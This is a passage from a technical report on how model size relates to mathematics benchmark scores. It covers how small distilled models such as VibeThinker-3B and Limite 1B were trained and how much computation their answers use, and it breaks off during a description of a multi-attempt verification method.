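The ceiling also lowers R² on AIME26. Eight of the 18 models have 20B parameters or more, and all eight score between 89.8% and 95.8%, but the fitted line keeps rising with size. Qwen3.5-4B reaches 84.0%, above the line's prediction for a model of its size. On IMO-AnswerBench the same eight models span 20.6 points, enough spread for a trend to be visible. A harder test with more problems is therefore a better measure of what size contributes among large models. Similar AIME scores are not good evidence that small and large models have equal mathematical ability.

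### Correlations in other studies

Several studies report a correlation coefficient, r, instead of R². The value of r ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, and its square equals R² when a line is fitted with one predictor.

Two of the 2026 studies concern mathematics or probability. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested nine open models on school word problems in eleven languages. The problems came from only eight templates, filled in with different numbers. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) had models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the model must name the biased button.

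Two other studies concern social reasoning and language. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 models stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away, and tested where the models expected the owner to look for it. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, asked models questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, and had human experts mark the answers. The table also includes the finance exams.

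| Study | Task | Mathematical? | Open models | Relationship between size and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | Multilingual word problems | Yes | 9 | r = 0.025 |
| Guiomar and colleagues | Finding the biased button | Partly (probability) | 19 | R² = 0.088; for training regime, R² = 0.862 |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Japanese finance exams | Partly (calculation and law) | 9 | r = 0.82 |
| Trott and colleagues | False-belief stories | No | 41 | About 8 points per tenfold increase |
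| Foster and colleagues | Literary and linguistic analysis | No, apart from some logic | 14 | No significant correlation |

The finance result corresponds to an R² of 0.67, close to the 0.71 for IMO-AnswerBench, while the word-problem result corresponds to almost exactly zero. Trott and colleagues report an R² of 0.44 for size, training tokens and instruction tuning together, so that figure is not comparable with the others.

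### Why the results disagree

The biggest reason is the mix of training methods. Three of Beesetty's nine models are reasoning-tuned and score 43.0% on average, while the other six average 10.1%. A reasoning-tuned 14B model scored 54.0% and a general 34B model 6.9%. When post-training makes that much difference and has little to do with size, it obscures whatever size contributes. The 20 models in the IMO-AnswerBench regression have all had post-training, most of it aimed at reasoning, so differences in training cause much less variation there.

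Base models have the same effect on Foster and colleagues' chart. DeepSeek V3's base model scored 2.7%, the post-trained V3 40.5% and the reasoning-tuned R1 49.1%, all at 671B parameters. A 46-point spread among models of the same size is bound to weaken a correlation with size. Gemma 4 31B scored higher than all three, at 51.1%.

In Guiomar and colleagues' comparison, training regime has an R² of 0.862, about ten times the figure for size, but this combines the effect of training with the effect of being allowed to reason in writing. They limited the models in the "base" group, many of which are instruction-tuned, to a single token per response, while the reasoning models could think at length before each choice. Adding size to training regime raises R² from 0.862 to 0.889, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation that regime leaves unexplained.

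Trott and colleagues also mixed base and instruction-tuned models, yet size was the only one of their three predictors with a significant effect. Part of the explanation is that they measured accuracy by comparing the probabilities each model gave to two possible locations. The models didn't have to write anything, so post-training had little opportunity to help. Even then, the best scores came from the 13B models in the OLMo 2 family, which also includes a 32B version. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on children's cognitive tasks, including mathematics. It also found that larger models were more accurate, with accuracy rising along a roughly S-shaped curve.

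Small samples and narrow size ranges add to the disagreement. With nine models, an r of 0.025 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.68, and an r of 0.82 has one from 0.34 to 0.96. Beesetty's models cover only about a twelvefold range, from roughly 4B to 47B. The published r matches a correlation with the raw parameter count. Using the logarithm of size instead raises it to 0.23, which is still weak.

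A few very large models can produce a strong correlation almost by themselves. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) warns of this in its own Qwen2.5 results, where four of the six models are below 10B and the other two are 32B and 72B. In the finance study, the two highest-scoring open models are Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, which both have 2.8 trillion parameters. Their scores are not independent, because the developer made K3.1 Pro by further post-training K3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a clear exception in the same study, beating three models in the trillion-parameter range by at least 11 points with about half as many parameters.

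Foster and colleagues find no significant correlations with size when they leave out three proprietary models. When they include those models and guess their sizes, r rises to 0.56, which is significant. The three models took the top three places, so assuming that they are very large is enough to create an upward trend.

A pooled chart also leaves out model family. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of freshly generated reasoning problems, family accounts for 68% to 78% of the variation in scores, although families also differ in typical size.

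The finance exams require more knowledge than the mathematics tests. When Sugiura and colleagues sorted the failed answers by cause, missing knowledge was the most common and calculation errors were rare. A larger model has more room to store tax rules and accounting standards, so a strong correlation between size and accuracy is less surprising on the exams than on word problems that require only arithmetic.

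The same study tested the models again with a terminal and web access, so they could look up what they did not know. All nine open models improved by 9.5 to 29.9 points, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 32.5 points to 18.2. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion parameters each, now had the two lowest scores.

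## Which small models match much larger ones, and how were they trained?

Several small models score about as well in mathematics as models many times their size. One of them, VibeThinker-3B, scores 30 points above the line fitted to 20 other open models. Nearly all of these small models were trained on solutions written by other, usually larger, models, and most were then trained with reinforcement learning.

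### The main cases

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a 671B reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. The smallest, at 1.5B, scored 28.9% on AIME24, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers. The 32B model scored about 7 points below R1 on the same test.

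The table below starts with that 32B model. All scores are for a single answer except those on MiniF2F, where a model has 32 attempts at each proof.

| Date | Small model | Base model | Test | Score | Larger model | Its score | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME24 | 72.6% | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 79.8% | 21 |
| Apr. 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | Phi-4 | AIME24 | 74.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 5 |
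| Mid-2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-4B | AIME25 | 81.3% | Qwen3-235B, original version | 81.5% | 59 |
| Nov. 2025 | VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME25 | 74.4% | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 70.0% | 447 |
| June 2026 | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | 78.3% | 224 |
| June 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover-4B | a Qwen model | MiniF2F (formal proofs) | 86.1% | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | 82.4% | 168 |
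| Sept. 2026 | Limite 1B (1.04B) | none, trained from scratch | HMMT, Feb. 2026 | 83.6% | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | 84.8% | 115 |

*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Sina Weibo's report on VibeThinker-1.5B, gives the scores for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The company's later report on VibeThinker-3B gives the score for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507.

Several of the larger models were already out of date when a small model caught up with them. VibeThinker-1.5B beat the January 2025 version of R1 ten months after that version came out. By then DeepSeek had released the May 2025 version, which scores 13 points higher than VibeThinker-1.5B on AIME25 and 29 points higher on HMMT25. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 equals the original Qwen3-235B, but a later Thinking version of the 235B model scores 92.3%. Better training methods raise the scores of large models too, so comparing a new small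 model with an older large one overstates how far small models have caught up.

VibeThinker-1.5B is still far ahead of other models of its size. The 2025 VibeThinker report lists six other 1.5B-parameter reasoning models, which scored between 21.0% and 34.4% on AIME25. VibeThinker's base model scored 4.3% on the same benchmark.

The base model also matters. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model and a 70B Llama model on the same R1 examples, and they scored 69.7% and 70.0% on AIME24. The Qwen model probably nearly matched one five times its size because it was better at mathematics before fine-tuning.

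Pythagoras-Prover-4B writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on the 244 competition statements in the MiniF2F test set. It proved about 210 within 32 attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved about 201. The difference of 3.7 percentage points is close to its standard error of 3.3, so the two models are roughly equal. Allowing 32 attempts is more reasonable here than on the AIME, because the checker can identify a valid proof without an answer key.

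Leang and colleagues built most of their training data with models of around 30B parameters, plus one of 235B. A 32B model, Goedel-Prover-V2, wrote many of the proofs, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The team trained a 4B model on the final set of about 800,000 verified examples, in order of difficulty. They then generated variants of these problems and fine-tuned the model again on its own proofs of them. Reinforcement learning added only modest gains. The 4B model scores 2 points below Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which scores 88.1% with the same number of attempts.

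Limite 1B is the newest and smallest model in the table. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe training the model from scratch on 237 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. It scores 94.0% on AIME26, level with VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2. The strongest open model in their comparison, the 753B GLM 5.2, is still clearly ahead, with 99.2% on AIME26 and 92.5% on the February 2026 HMMT. On the Apex Shortlist, a harder set of problems from MathArena, GLM 5.2 scores 68.1% and Limite 1B scores 50.8%.

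Prignano and colleagues also tested MiniCPM5-2B, another model from September 2026. It scores 90.2% on AIME26, the same as gpt-oss-20B, but only 26.9% on the Apex Shortlist.

*Agon* (2026) describes a method that trains models to compete and to exchange reasoning. A Qwen3-0.6B model trained this way scored 61% on 300 hard problems, while a 4B model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 59%. The 2-point lead is half its standard error, and the 0.6B model's score comes from a cascade of passes over each problem, whereas the 4B model had a single pass.

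Small models have caught up with larger ones in programming too. Qwen3.6-27B beat a predecessor 15 times its size on every coding test in Alibaba's comparison, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*.

### Training VibeThinker-3B, step by step

Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that VibeThinker-3B keeps the standard 36-layer architecture of its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba built for programming. Sina Weibo's contribution was the post-training.

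The team used an automated pipeline to turn existing problems with reliable answers into new ones, for example by combining concepts or changing the constraints. The new problems had no official answers, so stronger models solved each one several times, and the team took the majority answer as correct.

The stronger models wrote several complete solutions to each problem. The team kept different valid approaches so that the small model would learn more than one way to solve it. Filters removed repetitive text, badly posed problems, solutions with wrong answers and material that overlapped with the test sets.

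Fine-tuning had two stages. The model first trained for five passes on the whole collection, which also included programming, science and general conversation, and then for two more on a harder subset. Each problem in that subset had a solution of at least 5,000 tokens, and VibeThinker-1.5B had failed it on at least six of eight attempts.

**Merging specialists.** During fine-tuning, the team saved copies of the model at intervals and tested each copy in several domains. For each domain, they chose the copy with the highest Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct, and then merged the chosen copies by averaging their parameters. According to the 2025 VibeThinker report, fine-tuning should leave a model with a wide range of possible solutions, and reinforcement learning should then make the correct ones more likely. A copy with the best single-answer score may have a narrower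 range. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites work showing that high scores after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to later gains from reinforcement learning.

**Reinforcement learning** covered mathematics first, then programming, then science. A program checked final answers in mathematics, ran code against test cases, and compared science answers with reference answers. For VibeThinker-1.5B, the team had first limited solutions to 16,000 tokens and later raised the limit to 32,000. The 3B model did worse with gradual increases because the low early limit cut off long solutions and weakened its extended reasoning, so the team used a limit of 64,000 tokens throughout.

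In the last phase of the mathematics stage, Xu and colleagues moved some of the reward from long correct answers to short ones. A correct answer normally earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Their formula would give three correct answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84 points. The total is still 3, so the average reward for the problem does not change.

**Self-distillation.** Training a model on one subject after another can erase some of what it learned earlier. The team therefore collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each subject and fine-tuned a single model on them. They prioritized solutions to which this model still assigned fairly low probabilities, because it had more to learn from them, but discarded those with extremely low probabilities as likely errors.

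**Instruction training.** A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following instructions about matters such as format, order and number of items.

### Why problems solved about half the time teach most

In the reinforcement learning stages, Sina Weibo used a method it calls MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization (MGPO). It builds on an earlier method, GRPO, in which the model answers each problem several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

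If every answer in the group is correct, they all equal the average and the advantages are zero. The same happens if every answer is wrong. The model learns something only when the group contains both. When a share p of the answers is correct, the advantages are

correct answer: √((1 − p)/p)

wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

MGPO multiplies the advantages by a weight that is largest when p is 0.5:

w(p) = exp(−γ × D(p))

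D(p) = p × ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.5)

D measures how far the success rate is from an even split, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. At a success rate of 0.1,

D = 0.1 × ln 0.2 + 0.9 × ln 1.8 = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368

Xu and colleagues do not give their value of γ, so the table shows two possibilities.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance D | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
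| Weight if γ = 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Weight if γ = 5 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Advantage of a correct answer | +3.00 | +1.00 | +0.33 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.33 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Average size of the advantage, GRPO | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average size of the advantage, MGPO with γ = 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the model already learns most from problems it solves half the time, as the second-to-last row shows. MGPO increases this emphasis. Problems near 50% are also less likely to waste computation, because the model learns nothing when all its attempts at a problem get the same result. With eight attempts, the chance of that is 43% for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and below 1% for one it solves half the time.

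The weighting treats problems with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 alike, although a rare correct answer to a hard problem may be worth more than another correct answer to an easy one. Raschka notes that the VibeThinker-3B report doesn't include controlled comparisons for every stage, so it is unknown how much of the final score came from MGPO, self-distillation or the synthetic problems. Prignano and colleagues applied a similar preference more simply, by favouring training problems that Limite solved on about half of its attempts.

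### VibeThinker-3B beside three models of 671B or more

Xu and colleagues report the following scores. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are programming tests, BruMO is a contest held by Brown University, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | GLM-5 (744B) | Kimi K2.5 (1,000B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 91.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| AIME26 | 94.3% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
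| HMMT25 | 89.3% | 90.2% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| BruMO25 | 93.8% | 96.7% | – | 98.3% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | 78.3% | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2% | 80.8% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| OJBench | 38.6% | 48.4% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 87.6% |

In mathematics, VibeThinker-3B performs close to DeepSeek V3.2. On IMO-AnswerBench, the largest of the five mathematics tests, their scores differ by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 3. VibeThinker-3B is slightly behind on four of the five tests, so it may in fact be a little weaker.

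The report's abstract also describes VibeThinker-3B as matching or exceeding GLM-5, but in the table GLM-5 leads on every test that both models have results for. Its lead on IMO-AnswerBench is 6.1 points, about twice the standard error, and on HMMT25 VibeThinker-3B makes five times as many errors. Kimi K2.5 also scores higher than VibeThinker-3B on every test except AIME26, where the difference is negligible.

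These are single-answer scores, and sampling many answers raises most of them further. Prignano and colleagues, a separate team, reproduced several of them. They measured VibeThinker-3B at 93.9% on AIME26, 92.2% on AIME25 and 88.2% on HMMT25, all within about a point of the published figures. For VibeThinker-1.5B they found 72.9% on AIME25 and 50.5% on HMMT25, against 74.4% and 50.4% in the original report. These tests used the same problems, so contamination could still have inflated the scores.

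### What distillation and reinforcement learning each contribute

DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher model, and fine-tuned another only on examples generated by R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
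| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation produced higher scores on all four tests, with a 25.6-point lead on the AIME. Training the student this way also took much less computation, although R1 had to be trained first. In Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3-8B, distillation led by 10 points on AIME25.

Other comparisons show a smaller gap or favor reinforcement learning. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Mistral found that a distilled 24B model averaged 60.7% and one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.9%. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning outperformed distillation for models from 0.5B to 32B. Of two models that started from Qwen2.5-32B, the one trained by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6% on GSM8K, Minerva and MATH-500, and the one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%.

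These tests are much easier than the AIME, so they leave little room for scores to differ. The results also depend on training details. A second model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, probably because its training problems were too easy. The evidence favours distillation for hard competition mathematics, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning without a teacher may be especially difficult for small models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes early attempts with a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models did improve. Size was not the only obstacle, because DeepSeek had some success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME24, compared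 with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model.

Reinforcement learning seems mainly to make an ability more reliable when the model already has it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on 276 competition problems, with eight answers per problem. Given 24 attempts, the earlier model solved about three fifths of the problems that only the trained model had solved at first. After further sampling of both, the net gain was about 1.4 solvable problems per before-and-after pair. This fits Sina Weibo's view that fine-tuning supplies the range of solutions and reinforcement learning selects among them.

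Most recent small models use both methods. Prignano and colleagues published Limite's scores after each stage of post-training. Its base model scored 16.9% on AIME26 when prompted to reason, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Distillation from VibeThinker-3B brought the score to 81.7%, and the later stages together added about 12 points. The longer answers allowed after distillation account for part of the first increase.

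The later training stages matter more on harder tests. The table tracks Limite's performance on the February 2026 HMMT across these stages, with two limits on answer length. Preference training uses pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the better one.

| After this stage | Score, 61,000-token limit | Score, 127,000-token limit | Average length in tokens, longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 64.7% | 66.5% | 37,825 |
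| Preference training | 62.4% | 74.2% | 44,842 |
| First reinforcement learning run | 73.0% | 72.2% | 28,404 |
| Second run | 72.3% | 72.2% | 26,815 |
| Fine-tuning on weak areas | about 75.7% | 80.8% | 33,042 |
| Third run | – | 83.6% | 44,297 |

The first run of reinforcement learning appears to add 10.6 points with the shorter limit of 61,000 tokens, but it lowers the score by 2 points with the longer limit. Before this run, many of the model's answers were probably too long to finish within the shorter limit. Reinforcement learning cut their average length by more than a third, so more of them reached a final answer. The model became more efficient, but there is no sign that it could solve more problems.

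At the longer limit, the three runs together add less than 1 point on this test, compared with 7.7 points for preference training and 8.6 for fine-tuning. On the Apex Shortlist they add 3.0 points, because a gain of 7.4 in the third run outweighs a loss in the second. These figures don't cleanly separate the effect of each stage, because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, and the last fine-tuning stage used some solutions that Limite had generated after reinforcement learning.

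### The computation behind a small model

A distilled model depends on its teacher, but neither its parameter count nor its reported training cost includes the teacher. Sina Weibo put the post-training cost of VibeThinker-1.5B at $7,800, for 3,900 GPU hours at $2 an hour. The 2025 report compares this with $294,000 for R1's post-training. Both figures leave out base-model pretraining. The $7,800 also leaves out what other developers spent training the models whose solutions VibeThinker-1.5B learned from.

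Limite was trained through a long chain of teacher models. VibeThinker-3B, which had itself learned from stronger models, wrote 5.5 million solutions for it, totalling 26 billion tokens. At each position in these solutions, Limite learned from the probabilities that VibeThinker-3B gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. For Limite's preference training, Prignano and colleagues paired answers from Qwen3-32B with answers from Qwen3-0.6B and treated the larger model's answer as the better one. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 generation then supplied solutions in the areas where Limite was weak.

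Prignano and colleagues estimate that Limite's training took 1.71 × 10²¹ operations, excluding reinforcement learning. The 6ND formula gives about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, about 4,000 times as many. Limite runs as a one-billion-parameter model, but its ability depends on far more computation than its own training used.

Many students can share one teacher, so adding the teacher's full cost to each student's would be misleading. Distillation is cheap for anyone who already has access to a strong open model, but this does not show that a small model could have reached the same level if no larger model had existed. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its experiments that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

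A student model can outscore its main teacher. Limite scores 83.6% on the February 2026 HMMT, while its main teacher, VibeThinker-3B, scores 79.0%. VibeThinker-3B does better on ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn from recent research papers, with 29.8% to Limite's 25.1%.

### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain VibeThinker-3B's mixed results. In their view, solving a mathematics problem relies on a limited set of reusable skills, such as searching for an approach, checking constraints and correcting errors, and few parameters may be enough to hold these skills. Factual knowledge consists of many separate items, so a model needs more parameters to cover more of it. The hypothesis would explain why VibeThinker-3B is 2 points behind DeepSeek V3.2 on IMO-AnswerBench but 12 points behind on GPQA Diamond.

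The idea is plausible, but one model's scores cannot establish it. VibeThinker-3B's training concentrated on problems with checkable answers, so its weaker science score may reflect this training as well as how much it can store. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scores 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, 6 points above VibeThinker-3B, but 48.7% on IMO-AnswerBench, almost 28 points below. The GPQA score rose from 46.7% for VibeThinker-1.5B to 70.2% for VibeThinker-3B, which had twice the parameters but also a different base model and additional training in science.

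Limite is an extreme example of specialisation. When its developers asked it to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, its answer began by describing a cell that divides into two. This is weak evidence of how much knowledge one billion parameters can hold, because the developers excluded most non-mathematical text from its training.

DeepSeek's distilled models offer a somewhat fairer test, since they all learned from the same 800,000 examples.

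| Distilled model | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% |

The 14B Qwen and 70B Llama models are level on the AIME, while the Llama model is 6 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. The hypothesis predicts this, although the two base models differ in more than size. The results from the four Qwen models support it less. The AIME score rises by 41 points from 1.5B to 14B, and the GPQA score rises by 25. Both rise by about 3 points from 14B to 32B. Percentage points on the two tests are not strictly comparable, and GPQA questions require reasoning as well as knowledge. Still, with the same teaching material, mathematical reasoning depended on size at least as visibly as science did. VibeThinker-3B shows that more intensive post-training can overcome much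 of that dependence in mathematics. Its developers did not test whether equally intensive training could do the same for knowledge.

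## How much of the match is bought with longer answers?

A model's parameter count does not show how much computation it uses on a problem. A small model can write a longer answer than a large one, or make several attempts. A single answer from VibeThinker-3B probably takes less computation than one from DeepSeek V3.2. But VibeThinker-3B's highest published scores come from 32 attempts per problem, which together probably take more.

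### The cost of an answer

A model does about two operations per active parameter for every token it generates, so the cost of an answer is roughly

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

A dense 3B model does about 6 billion operations per token. DeepSeek V3.2, with 37B active parameters, does 74 billion, or 12 times as many, although it has 224 times as many parameters in total.

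The table applies the formula to published answer lengths. The DeepSeek figures come from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and the Qwen3 figures come from *SAT* (2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning. V3.2-Speciale is a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek trained with a looser limit on length.

| Model | Active parameters | Test | Score | Average tokens | Operations per answer (× 10¹⁴) |
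|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1.04B | HMMT, Feb. 2026 | 83.6% | 44,297 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | AIME25 | 50.0% | 12,720 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | AIME25 | 63.3% | 12,203 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37B | AIME25 | 93.1% | 16,000 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37B | HMMT, Feb. 2025 | 92.5% | 19,000 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37B | IMO-AnswerBench | 78.3% | 27,000 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 37B | IMO-AnswerBench | 84.5% | 45,000 | 33.3 |

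Limite writes more than twice as many tokens per HMMT problem as DeepSeek V3.2 but does about a fifteenth of the arithmetic. (The two models took different years' contests, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Xu and colleagues do not give average answer lengths for VibeThinker-3B, but its context length, the most text it can handle at once, limits how much arithmetic it can use on a problem. It would have to write 197,000 tokens to match the arithmetic DeepSeek V3.2 uses on average for an AIME25 problem, which is more than its context length of 131,072 tokens. During reinforcement learning, its answers were limited to 64,000 tokens. An answer of that length takes 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, about a third of DeepSeek's average.

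The formula leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention requires more computing per token as the answer gets longer. *Kinetics* (2025) argues that attention, rather than parameter count, becomes the main factor in how much computing a long answer requires. It also argues that earlier studies overestimated the efficiency of small models because they ignored the time spent reading stored data from memory.

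Raschka describes VibeThinker-3B as having 36 layers with a width of 2,048, which is enough for a rough estimate of how much arithmetic attention takes. To generate a new token, each layer does about four operations per unit of width for each earlier token, two to compare it with the new token and two to combine the results. That makes 4 × 36 × 2,048, or about 295,000 operations per earlier token. Once the answer reaches 20,000 tokens, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the calculations that use the model's parameters.

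Including attention raises VibeThinker-3B's total for a 64,000-token answer from 3.8 × 10¹⁴ to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations. This is still less than the 11.8 × 10¹⁴ for DeepSeek V3.2, even though that figure excludes attention. VibeThinker-3B therefore does not get its single-answer scores by using more compute than DeepSeek V3.2.

It is less certain that VibeThinker-3B uses less computation than a model with few active parameters. *ReFormBench* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120B at 116.8B total parameters, 39 times as many as VibeThinker-3B, but only 5.1B active parameters, so gpt-oss-120B does only 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token. The two models score 75.6% and 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench. If VibeThinker-3B's answers are on average 1.7 times as long, the two models do about the same amount of arithmetic per answer.

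### When the smaller model costs more

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *OckBench* that a small model used more computation than a much larger one and still did worse. They gave models 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Qwen3.5-9B wrote 116,200 tokens per problem on average and solved 21.5% of them. The 397B model in the same family, which has 17B active parameters, wrote 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. By the formula, the 9B model did 2.3 times as much arithmetic per problem, and more than seven times as much per problem solved.

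The result is probably an extreme case, because Du and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which answer lengths varied widely between models. They also had each model always pick its most likely next token, which can get a model stuck repeating itself.

Smaller models do not always write longer answers. In the *SAT* results, Qwen3's 4B, 8B and 32B models averaged between 12,200 and 12,900 tokens on AIME25 and scored 50.0%, 60.0% and 63.3%, respectively. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) reports averages of 13,980 tokens for Qwen3-30B and 16,849 for Qwen3-235B on 1,438 olympiad problems. Within this family, the larger models write answers of similar length but use more computation per token.

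Large open models can give answers that are just as long. On the mathematics problems in *OckBench*, Kimi K2.6 averaged 53,082 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 111,211 at its highest reasoning setting. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports averages of 48,400 tokens for Kimi K3 and 61,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on its problems. Current reasoning models in general give long answers, so this is not a special technique that small models use to match large ones.

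### What length buys with the same weights

The gpt-oss models have three reasoning-effort settings, which change how long the models reason but not their parameters. For *Scorio Math*, a public dataset of model answers, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20B on each problem 80 times at each setting.

| gpt-oss-20B | AIME26 | Answers cut off, AIME26 | HMMT, Feb. 2026 | Answers cut off, HMMT |
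|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 42.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 0.0% |
| Medium effort | 77.7% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 0.5% |
| High effort | 87.6% | 10.0% | 62.5% | 23.9% |

Going from low to high reasoning effort adds 45 points to gpt-oss-20B's score on AIME26. At low effort it scores 42.5%, the same as Gemma 4 E4B, and at high effort it comes within 2 points of Gemma 4 31B. A single model can therefore cover almost the whole range of scores in the Gemma 4 family, depending on how long it reasons.

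The high-effort scores would probably be higher if the model could write longer answers. Nearly a quarter of the HMMT answers reached the length limit before the model gave a final answer, and the marking program counted them as wrong.

Long reasoning can lower a model's score when the token limit is tight. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens. The model scored 60.0% in thinking mode and 98.3% with thinking off. At 2,048 tokens the two modes tied at 92.5%, though on only 40 problems. On AIME25, thinking mode needed a higher limit to catch up. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model scored 23.3% with thinking off. In thinking mode, it scored 16.7% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 56.7% with about 16,000.

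VibeThinker-3B needs even more tokens on hard problems. On the model's Hugging Face page, one user complained that it often stopped before it had finished its reasoning. WeiboAI, the developers' account, replied that difficult logic problems may need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens. A much shorter limit will probably lower scores below the published ones.

Some of the length is unnecessary, though. Du and colleagues averaged the parameters of two versions of Qwen3-4B, with 60% weight on the version trained for long reasoning and 40% on the one trained to answer more directly. The merged model wrote 12,092 tokens per mathematics problem instead of 27,238, and its accuracy fell only from 22.0% to 20.0%. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty shortened a 7B model's answers by 43% and slightly raised its accuracy.

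### Thirty-two attempts and a weighted vote

VibeThinker-3B gets its highest scores with a method that Xu and colleagues call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR). The model attempts each problem 32 times. From each attempt, it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends. It then tries to prove or refute each claim and marks it as valid (1) or invalid (0).

The reliability score of an attempt is the average of its five verdicts, raised to the fifth power:

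r = (valid claims / 5)⁵

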